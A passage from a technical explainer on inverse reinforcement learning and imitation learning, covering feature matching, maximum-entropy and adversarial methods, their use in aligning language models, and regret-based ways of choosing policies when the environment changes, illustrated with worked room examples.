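The linear program can do worse than multiplicative weights when several policies have the same smallest lead. In the room example, suppose the designer is unsure about C and includes both its indicator and the indicator's negative. The best guaranteed lead is then zero, and any policy that avoids C and spends at least 8.1 in B achieves it. The linear program may return either "always go to B" or a copy of the expert's delay. Multiplicative weights returns "always go to B", because the two weights on C cancel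 and leave only B's reward.

Something similar may explain the results in their driving simulator. For three experts, each good at only one of speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, multiplicative weights did better than the linear program on average under random rewards. With the fast expert, multiplicative weights averaged 9.83, the linear program 8.84 and the expert itself 8.25. The scale is unclear, since evenly drawn weights that sum to 1 could give at most about 6.7, but the ranking was the same for all three experts. Syed, Bowling and Schapire attribute the linear program's lower averages to its failure to break ties well.

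### Many policies match the same features

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that feature matching merely replaces one ambiguity with another. Many rewards explain a policy, but many policies and mixtures also have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng offer no principle for choosing among them. For example, at least three kinds of behaviour have feature expectations of (8.1, 0):

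- waiting one extra step in A, then staying in B;
- staying in A for the whole episode with probability 0.1, and otherwise going straight to B;
- choosing B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1 at every step.

They have the same value under every reward on B and C, so the choice doesn't affect Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. But it does matter if someone wants to predict the expert, or if the reward depends on something the features omit, such as the effort of changing rooms.

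Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the features. In a deterministic environment, this gives

P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f)

where f is the path's total of each feature. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a higher reward makes a path exponentially more likely. To fit θ, the learner raises the weights of features that the expert has more of than its own current distribution does, and lowers the others, until the totals match.

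If the environment is random, the entropy of whole paths also counts the environment's own randomness. Suppose two actions are equally good, but one has a certain outcome and the other leads to one of two states with equal probability. Maximising path entropy gives the uncertain action a probability of 2/3, for no reason other than that its result is unpredictable. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore counts only the randomness of the agent's choices, the causal entropy H(π), which gives each action a probability of 1/2. The corresponding game is

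max over π of [ min over θ of H(π) + θ·(µ(π) − µ_E) ]

The adversary's weights θ are unbounded, so it can make the penalty for any mismatch arbitrarily large. The learner therefore has to match the expert exactly, which makes the second term zero and leaves only the entropy to maximise. Of the three kinds of behaviour above, the third has the highest causal entropy. It treats the expert's single delay as a ten per cent chance of choosing A at every step, even after reaching B, though an observer who had watched the expert settle in B would not expect this.

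The expert also never visits C, so an exact match requires C's weight to fall without limit. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that allowing some error in each feature's estimate amounts to penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values, which discourages such extreme weights.

They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They gave it the start and end of 7,403 withheld trips, and its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of the distance with the driver's route on average. The average was 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. This is good evidence about prediction, but the test didn't measure loss under a hidden reward or include the projection method.

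### A neural network as the adversary

All these methods depend on someone choosing good features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that Abbeel and Ng's game and Syed and Schapire's differ only in the class of costs, then let the adversary use any function of the state and action. Without a penalty on large rewards, the learner would have to match the expert's whole occupancy measure. With only a few recorded trajectories, it could then never visit a state or take an action that wasn't in the recordings.

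Ho and Ermon therefore charge the adversary for its choice of reward, in a way that turns the game into a classification problem. A neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state and action came from the learner and not the expert. The learner gets a high reward, −log D(s,a), where it looks like the expert. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Collect trajectories from the current policy and adjust the discriminator to separate them better from the expert's.
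2. Adjust the policy to increase its reward, with a limit on how far it can change in one update.

Suppose the expert always goes to B, the learner goes to C in a tenth of its episodes, and the discriminator sees only the room. The best discriminator gives D = 0.9/(0.9 + 0) = 1 in C, 8.1/(8.1 + 9) = 0.47 in B and 0.5 in A. The rewards are 0 in C, 0.75 in B and 0.69 in A, so the learner stops going to C. Once it matches the expert, D is 0.5 in every room the expert visits, so successful training ends with a degenerate reward that is the same in all of those rooms.

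With an ideal discriminator, the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only if they are equal. Let J be this divergence after scaling each measure to sum to 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the loss is at most 2√J/(1 − γ) under every reward between −1 and 1, even if no one has listed suitable features. In the example, J is about 0.065, so the bound is 5.1, while the actual worst case is 1.8.

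In practice the learner doesn't know J. A trained discriminator gives only a lower bound on it, even with unlimited samples, because a better discriminator might find a difference that this one misses. Abbeel and Ng's t, however, is an upper bound on the worst-case loss when the feature expectations are exact. Ho and Ermon's proof that the game has a solution assumes finite sets of states and actions and relies on the set of occupancy measures being convex. A policy network's parameters don't preserve this convexity, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's theorems bound the numbers of rounds and demonstrations needed, but Ho and Ermon give no such bounds.

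Ho and Ermon tested their method on nine simulated control tasks, comparing it with behaviour cloning and with versions of the two linear games that also used neural-network policies. The linear games came close to the expert on the simple tasks, but on a four-legged robot called Ant they did worse than random actions. Ho and Ermon's method almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never got above 60 per cent. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. The new method also needed about as much practice in the environment as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

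The class of rewards can also be broader than those built from a short list of features but narrower than all possible functions. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes InfoGAIL, a variant in which the reward may differ between two situations by no more than the distance between them. The worst-case loss is then the Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how much time the learner spends in the wrong place and how far away that place is. The table uses the same learner, which goes to C in a tenth of its episodes.

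| Rewards the adversary may choose | Worst-case loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | Distance between feature expectations | 1.27 |
| Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | Largest shortfall in one feature | 0.9 |
| Rewards that differ by at most the distance between rooms | Wasserstein distance | 0.9 if B and C are 1 apart |
| Any reward between −1 and 1 | Sum of the absolute differences in occupancy | 1.8 |

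### A reward or a classifier

In an Arbital post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with his own proposal. He prefers to call their reward a classifier, because it need not describe what anyone values. The name fits Ho and Ermon's discriminator even better, since its final output is constant. Christiano also recommends multiplicative weights to keep the two sides from cycling.

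Reading the reward as a classifier suggests a remedy when the learner cannot do everything the expert can. In Christiano's video-game example, the classifier identifies the human because the human collects a star that the learner cannot. He proposes that the human inspect the classifier, stop collecting stars and demonstrate again. The human and the learner then work together to produce good play that the classifier cannot tell apart. This remedy would be odd if the classifier were read as a reward, because the human would be avoiding something valuable. Christiano accepts that imitation reproduces the expert's quirks, but argues that it need not stop at unaided human ability, because the expert can use AI systems while demonstrating.

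### Demonstrations for language models

For a language model, a prompt and its response can serve as the trajectory. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as inverse reinforcement learning. The reward model learns to distinguish the expert's responses from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce responses that resemble the expert's. Supervised fine-tuning, which directly trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations, has the same objective but doesn't require the policy to be optimal for some reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses a similar game for reasoning tasks where no program can check the answers. Its critic also learns to reason before judging which answer is the expert's.

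In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) return to a short list of features and cite Abbeel and Ng as a foundation. They describe each response by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their discriminator is a logistic classifier that uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. With equal numbers of expert and learner responses, the best such classifier gives every response the same probability exactly when the two groups have the same average on all 44 terms. Their game is therefore a form of feature matching, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

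They collected 4,000 responses from GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. A third model judged the results against the original Qwen. The figures leave out ties.

| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Discriminator reward only | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then discriminator reward | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |

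The last row resembles a known-sign assumption with the weights already fixed, and it did worse than fine-tuning alone. Matching how the expert combined the features worked better than assuming that both scores should always be higher. But one model's judgments of another's outputs are weak evidence of what adults or children would prefer, and the method has no guarantee for a hidden reward.

One of their tests supports Christiano's choice of word. A discriminator that separated GPT-5.1's responses well from GPT-OSS-20B's was much less useful for choosing among GPT-OSS-20B's responses. The response it ranked highest of 16 beat a random alternative only 58.2 per cent of the time, again excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar. The discriminator had also learnt to tell the two models apart, which need not involve the differences that make one GPT-OSS-20B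 response better than another.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation with several agents, still builds on the equivalence between Ho and Ermon's game and matching occupancy measures.

### Experts who see more than the learner

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) consider demonstrations that omit something that influenced the expert. For example, drone footage of a motorway may show how drivers react to the car ahead without showing its tail lights. A learner that imitates the drivers from this footage can perform badly even if they drove optimally.

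Suppose a light in room A shows whether B or C has a reward of 1 in the current episode, each with probability 1/2. The expert sees the light, goes to the room with the reward and collects 9. The recordings show only the rooms, so the expert's feature expectations are (1, 4.5, 4.5). A learner that cannot see the light matches these expectations by choosing B or C at random, so its distance from the expert is zero, but it collects only 4.5 on average. It loses the other 4.5 because the reward depends on something outside the features. Changing which weights the adversary may choose would not reveal this loss.

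Bareinboim and colleagues use a causal diagram, which records what influences what, to work out when the learner can do as well as the expert despite such gaps. They also extend inverse reinforcement learning to these settings, so that a learner that knows something about the form of the reward can beat the expert. They credit Syed and Schapire, among others, with showing this in the ordinary case.

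In one of their examples, action 1 earns a reward of α, and a driver takes it with probability 0.9 because of operational error. If α is known to be positive, the learner should always take action 1, which earns α instead of 0.9α. If α could have either sign, the learner has to match the driver's probability of 0.9. In the room with the light, knowing that both rooms are sometimes rewarded does not help, since no policy that ignores the light can collect more than 4.5.

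## Choosing a policy for a new environment

So far the learner has acted in the environment where it watched the expert. Suppose instead that the expert always went to B, but B has since closed. The action "go to B" now leaves the learner where it is, so if it starts in A, it can only divide its time between A and C. The learner has to act even though the demonstrations contain no example of this situation.

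### Why the 2004 guarantee does not carry over

Abbeel and Ng's inequality does not use the transition probabilities, so it still holds between a learner in the new environment and the expert in the old one. But with B closed, the learner cannot get close to the expert's feature expectations. Even the best mixture of staying in A and going to C is 11.02 away from them.

In other cases the learner can match the expert's feature expectations but shouldn't. Suppose the door from A to B used to stick, so that 30 per cent of attempts failed. With γ = 0.9, the expert's discounted time in A was 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.3), or about 1.37, and its feature expectations were about (1.37, 8.63, 0). After the door is repaired, a learner that matches these numbers has to linger in A, although it could go straight to B and reach (1, 9, 0). If the expert was optimal, B is at least as good as A, so lingering gains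 nothing and may lose reward.

Both problems arise because the learner's standard is what the expert achieved in the old environment. In the new environment, the learner may be unable to meet that standard, or may be able to exceed it.

### The largest regret over the feasible set

Regret compares the learner with the best policy available in the new environment, so the standard changes when the environment does. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that a learner should consider every reward that fits the demonstrations and make the choice whose worst-case error is smallest. For a learner that has to act, this means choosing the policy π that minimises

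max over r in F of [ max over π′ of V′(π′, r) − V′(π, r) ]

where V′(π, r) is the value of π in the new environment under reward r, and F is the feasible set, limited to rewards of bounded size. If the new environment comes with a constraint, such as a limit on fuel, both π and π′ have to obey it.

Lazzati and Metelli point out that Abbeel and Ng's method can be read as the same rule with the expert's value in place of the best achievable value. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng used the demonstrations to obtain µ_E and let the adversary choose any reward in a ball. The new rule uses the demonstrations only to determine which rewards belong to F, so unlike the 2004 bound, it needs a model of the expert. If the expert went to B by mistake, the true reward may lie outside F, and a worst case over F then gives no guarantee.

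In the old environment the two versions agree for an optimal expert, because the expert's value is the best achievable under every reward in F. They differ once B is closed. Suppose the rewards depend only on the room and lie between −1 and 1, so that F contains all such rewards with r_B ≥ r_A and r_B ≥ r_C. If C is better than A, staying in A has a regret of 9(r_C − r_A), which reaches its maximum of 18 when (r_A, r_B, r_C) = (−1, 1, 1). Going to C also has a regret of 18 under (1, 1, −1). A mixture that stays in A with probability p has a worst regret equal to the larger of 18p and 18(1 − p), so the even mixture is best.

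| Policy with B closed | Worst regret | Worst loss relative to the expert's old value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 18 | 18 |
| Always go to C | 18 | 18 |
| Even mixture of the two | 9 | 18 |

The learner cannot use the last column to choose a policy. The column's worst case is the reward (−1, 1, −1), under which the expert collected 8 in the old environment and every policy collects −10 in the new one. The learner's choice makes no difference under that reward, so its regret is zero.

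The split is even because the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either room. If a reward is in F, so is the reward with the values of A and C exchanged.

### Hedging between candidate rewards

The learner has to choose the even mixture directly, because it cannot find the mixture by planning with a single reward. Every reward makes A optimal, or C, or both, and if they tie, the planner may pick the room that is worse under the true reward. The worst-case regret is therefore 18 for any reward the learner plans with.

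In other problems a single reward is enough, but the best one may be a reward that the learner knows to be false. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, an agent acts once and has three actions, worth either (1, 0, 0.5) or (0, 1, 0.5). Planning with either candidate can lose 1 if the other is the true one, while planning with a made-up reward that favours the third action loses 0.5 in both cases. In another of their examples, a driver who is late does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. An observer wants to predict the driver's speed on a day with time to spare, and has two possible explanations, one predicting 100 and the other 50. A prediction of 75 has the smallest worst-case error, but neither explanation allows it, and it doesn't help anyone find out which explanation is right.

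Skalse and colleagues would call the data insufficient in all these cases, because the right answer differs between the candidate rewards. Lazzati and Metelli use a weaker test, which asks only whether some choice has an acceptably small error under every candidate. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0 under one reward, and 1 − Δ and 1 under another. Always taking the first action loses at most Δ, which may be negligible. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the two actions equally is better still, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and has a worst-case regret of Δ/(1 + Δ). With Δ = 0.1, it takes the first action about 91 per cent of the time and loses at most about 0.09.

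### The choice of bound

Without a bound on the rewards, we cannot use the rule to choose between policies. The feasible set contains every positive multiple of each of its members, so with B closed every policy would have infinite worst regret. In their later paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli construct a similar case and conclude that the rule needs a bounded set. They add that the bias a particular bound introduces is unclear.

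The bound can change the decision, because it sets how much each candidate reward counts. Suppose the learner has narrowed the possibilities to (0, 1, 0.9) and (0, 1, −1). Staying in A has a regret of 8.1 under the first reward, and going to C has a regret of 9 under the second. The worst regret is smallest when the learner goes to C in 47 per cent of episodes. If the learner instead scales every reward to run from 0 to 1, the second reward becomes (0.5, 1, 0). Going to C then has a regret of only 4.5 under that reward, and the worst regret is smallest when the learner goes to C in 64 per cent of episodes. The expert's possible preferences are the same in both cases, and no demonstration could show which scale is correct.

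### Why the worst case is hard to compute

For a fixed policy, Abbeel and Ng's loss is a linear function of the reward, so finding the worst reward in a ball is easy. Regret is harder to maximise because the best competing policy also depends on the reward. The term max over π′ of V′(π′, r) is convex because it is the largest of many linear functions of r, and regret is still convex after subtracting the linear term V′(π, r). Lazzati and Metelli explain that maximising a convex function is hard in general. The maximum lies at a corner of the set, but there may be very many corners, and a search that always moves uphill can stop at the wrong one.

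With B closed, the learner can check the two competing policies in turn, since the regret against each is linear. Abbeel and Ng's grid has far too many policies for that, but the learner can work with a short list of candidate rewards instead. It first computes the best achievable value for each reward on the list, then uses a linear program over occupancy measures to find the policy whose largest shortfall from those values is smallest. That shortfall is only a lower bound on the true worst regret, because a reward missing from the list may produce a larger regret.

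The problem is also much easier if the learner only has to compare two given policies. Lazzati and Metelli estimate the difference between the policies' values, which is linear in the reward. If the difference ranges from m to M over the feasible set, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, (m + M)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. An estimate computed from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by twice as much.

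They tested this on a simulated three-lane road, comparing a policy that always steers left with one that always steers right. The reward depends on whether the agent meets a ball, a square or a triangle. From six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, their algorithm found that the left policy's advantage lay between −0.62 and 1.02. It took the midpoint, 0.2, as its estimate, while the true advantage was 0.39. The estimate has the right sign, but the range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to establish which policy was better. In the closed-room example, the difference between staying in A and going to C ranges from −18 to 18, and the midpoint is zero.

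### The case for averaging

In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any feasible reward and plan with it, which works if that reward happens to be the expert's. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over the feasible rewards, and average-case methods minimise the average regret under some weighting of them. Lazzati and Metelli prefer average-case methods as a compromise, because they consider best-case methods too optimistic and worst-case methods potentially too conservative.

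Averaging also makes the computation easier. The average regret of a policy π is

average over r of [ max over π′ of V′(π′, r) ] − average over r of V′(π, r)

The first term does not depend on π, so the learner can ignore it. The second term contains V′(π, r), which is linear in r, so its average over r is the value of π under the average reward. The learner therefore only needs to find the average reward and plan with it once.

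The answer still depends on how the feasible rewards are weighted. An obvious choice is to weight equally all those with entries between −1 and 1, a set known as a hypercube. Lazzati and Metelli object that this favours some policies over others. In their example, an agent in room 1 can stay there or move permanently to room 2, which offers two actions with separate rewards. If all the rewards are random and the agent is very patient, it should stay in room 1 only if the reward for staying beats both of those in room 2, which happens a third of the time. Two of the four deterministic policies stay in room 1, so each of these is optimal with probability 1/6, while each of the other two is optimal with probability 1/3.

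Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias because someone with no information should consider every policy equally likely. But one could argue that room 2 is a better choice, since it offers two chances of a good reward. They also prove that the imbalance disappears on average if the transition probabilities are random.

### The reward centroid

Their own weighting uses the formula for the feasible set, in which a reward consists of a free number V(s) for each state and an advantage A(s,a) that is zero for the expert's actions and at most zero for the others. They limit the sizes of V and A rather than limiting the rewards directly. The limit on V includes a policy-dependent factor, which they choose so that every deterministic policy gets the same total weight in the expert's environment. In the new environment, the totals may differ.

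The average reward, or centroid, then follows by symmetry. V is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages to zero and drops out. If A can go down to −c, it averages −c/2 for each action that the expert rejected. In a state that the expert never visited, each of the M actions is equally likely to be the best, so each has an average of −(c/2)(M − 1)/M. Adding c/2 to everything and dividing by c/2 gives

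- 1 for the expert's action in a state it visited,
- 0 for any other action in a state it visited,
- 1/M for every action in a state it never visited.

Unlike the worst-case rule, this one does not depend on how large the rewards may be, because the limits on V and A have dropped out. A learner that plans with the centroid does as well as the expert in the expert's own environment, provided the expert was optimal. The learner needs only a record of which actions the expert took in which states. If a deterministic expert visits 100 states, reaching each in at least a tenth of its episodes, about 76 demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 per cent probability. Each demonstration must have at least as many steps as the environment has states.

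In the rooms example, the expert visited A and B, so "go to B" has a centroid reward of 1 in both, and the other actions there have 0. Every action in C has 1/3. If B is locked, a learner in A can keep trying "go to B" and collect 1 per step, for a total of 10. Going to C would earn 0 on the first step and 1/3 on each step after that, for a total of 3, so the learner stays at the locked door. If B is open but a constraint forbids entering it, the learner can't choose "go to B". Staying in A is then worth 0, so the learner goes to C.

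In both versions, the learner must choose between A and C. The demonstrations contain no evidence about that choice, yet the centroid favors one room each time. The favored room changes because the centroid assigns rewards to actions, so "go to B" earns its reward even when it no longer leads to B. A designer who believes that the expert cared about rooms should consider only rewards that depend only on the room. If the weighting treats A and C alike, their average rewards are then equal, and the learner has no reason to prefer either.

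Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency to repeat actions. On a 10 by 10 grid, the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment the arrow actions are reversed, so the action for moving right moves the agent left. A learner planning with the centroid tries to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert took them. Its policy is similar to the one that most closely matches the expert's visits to states and actions. The main difference is that the centroid weights all the states the expert visited equally, while the closest-matching policy gives more weight to those where the expert spent more discounted time. An expert who moved right to reach a place on the right would have used the opposite action in the new environment. The simulations do not specify a true reward, so they cannot show which policy has less regret. The main comparison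 also does not include the worst-case rule.

### Is the worst case too conservative?

With B closed and nothing else known, the worst-case rule does as well on average as any other choice. If all feasible room rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the rewards of A and C differ by 0.5 on average, and each room is the better one half the time. Staying in A, going to C and every mixture of the two therefore all have an average regret of 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. A learner that minimizes average regret has no reason to prefer any of them, while the worst-case rule chooses the even mixture, which halves the largest possible regret.

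The rule performs poorly when the learner has reliable odds but ignores them. For the earlier candidates (0, 1, 0.9) and (0, 1, −1), suppose experience with similar experts gives the first a probability of 90 per cent. The table also includes a rule based on the learner's lowest possible value instead of its largest regret.

| Rule | Share of episodes in C | Value under (0, 1, 0.9) | Value under (0, 1, −1) | Average regret |
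|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average regret | 100% | 8.1 | −9 | 0.9 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 47% | 3.8 | −4.3 | 4.3 |
| Largest worst-case value | 0% | 0 | 0 | 7.3 |

Someone who trusts the 90 per cent and will face many such choices has good reason to call the worst-case rules too conservative. But Lazzati and Metelli's centroid does not rest on such odds. They use their weighting as a mathematical tool, and write that they do not assume the expert's reward comes from it. A low average regret under that weighting therefore does not predict how much the learner will lose.

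The argument for caution is strongest when one bad outcome would be unacceptable. If C might contain a pedestrian, a good average result doesn't justify going there. Maximising the worst-case value keeps the learner out of C, but minimising the worst-case regret still sends it there in almost half of its episodes, and it loses 9 in each of those episodes if C is harmful.

That rule has its own weakness. It compares values under different rewards, and those values depend on a constant that cannot be inferred from behaviour. Adding 1 to every entry of (0, 1, −1) gives (1, 2, 0), which describes the same preferences. Staying in A is then worth 10 and going to C is worth 1, so the rule sends the learner to C in 58 per cent of episodes. Regret does not change when a constant is added, because the constant raises the best policy's value and the learner's by the same amount. A designer who wants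 to rule out disasters therefore has to say what counts as an acceptable outcome, for example that staying in A is safe and has a value of zero.

### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik's *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) lets the user choose a point between the two extremes. It starts from a probability distribution over rewards, and chooses the policy that maximises

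λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance over the worst part of the distribution)

The second term is the conditional value at risk. If the worst part is a tenth of the distribution, for example, this term is the policy's average performance under the tenth of rewards where it does worst. With λ = 1, only the overall average counts, and lower values of λ give more weight to bad cases.

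In the example with 90 per cent odds, the worst tenth consists only of the reward (0, 1, −1) for any policy that sometimes goes to C. If performance means value, a learner that goes to C with probability p has an average of 6.39p and a worst-tenth average of −9p. The objective is then p(15.39λ − 9), so the learner always goes to C when λ is above about 0.58 and stays in A below that. If performance means negative regret, the learner switches at the same λ, but below it chooses the mixture that goes to C in 47 per cent of episodes.

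*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* concludes that its method performed better overall than two existing methods, one that optimized for the worst case and one that ignored risk. But no single policy is best for every attitude to risk, and the user must choose from the family of policies the method produces.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a follow-up, explains that the method needs only a linear program, solvable in polynomial time, when the sets of states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known. It derives a version that improves a policy by gradient steps, for tasks with continuous states and actions and unknown dynamics. Obtaining the distribution over rewards may be harder. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually has to solve a decision problem repeatedly to produce it, and the result depends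 on a prior and on a model of the expert's mistakes. For example, suppose B is closed and the prior treats A and C alike. Each then has an even chance of being the better room, and demonstrations of an optimal expert who always went to B don't change those odds.

### Asking before acting

A large worst-case error can also be a reason not to act yet. Lazzati and Metelli recommend comparing the smallest achievable worst-case error with the error the user can tolerate. If it is too large, the user can gather more feedback or make a stricter assumption about the expert. Suppose B is still open, and the user assumes only that the expert's regret is at most 1.8. Another room's reward could then exceed B's by 0.2, and following the expert could lose 1.8 in reward. If the user assumes instead that the expert is optimal, the computed regret falls to zero, but the learner's actual regret does not change.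 The calculation now leaves out the risk that the assumption is false.

More feedback reduces the regret without this problem, as long as the answers are truthful. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies regret to asking about an unknown reward. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the feedback that guarantees the largest reduction in worst-case error, whatever the answer is.

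With B closed and rewards between −1 and 1, the learner starts with a worst regret of 9. Asking whether B's reward is above zero may not reduce it, because a "yes" leaves A and C as uncertain as before. Asking whether C's reward is above zero reduces the worst regret to 6 whatever the answer. After a "yes", for example, staying in A could lead to a regret of 18 but going to C could lead to at most 9, so the learner goes to C in two thirds of its episodes. Asking which of A and C the expert prefers reduces the regret to zero, and the learner doesn't need to know either room's reward.
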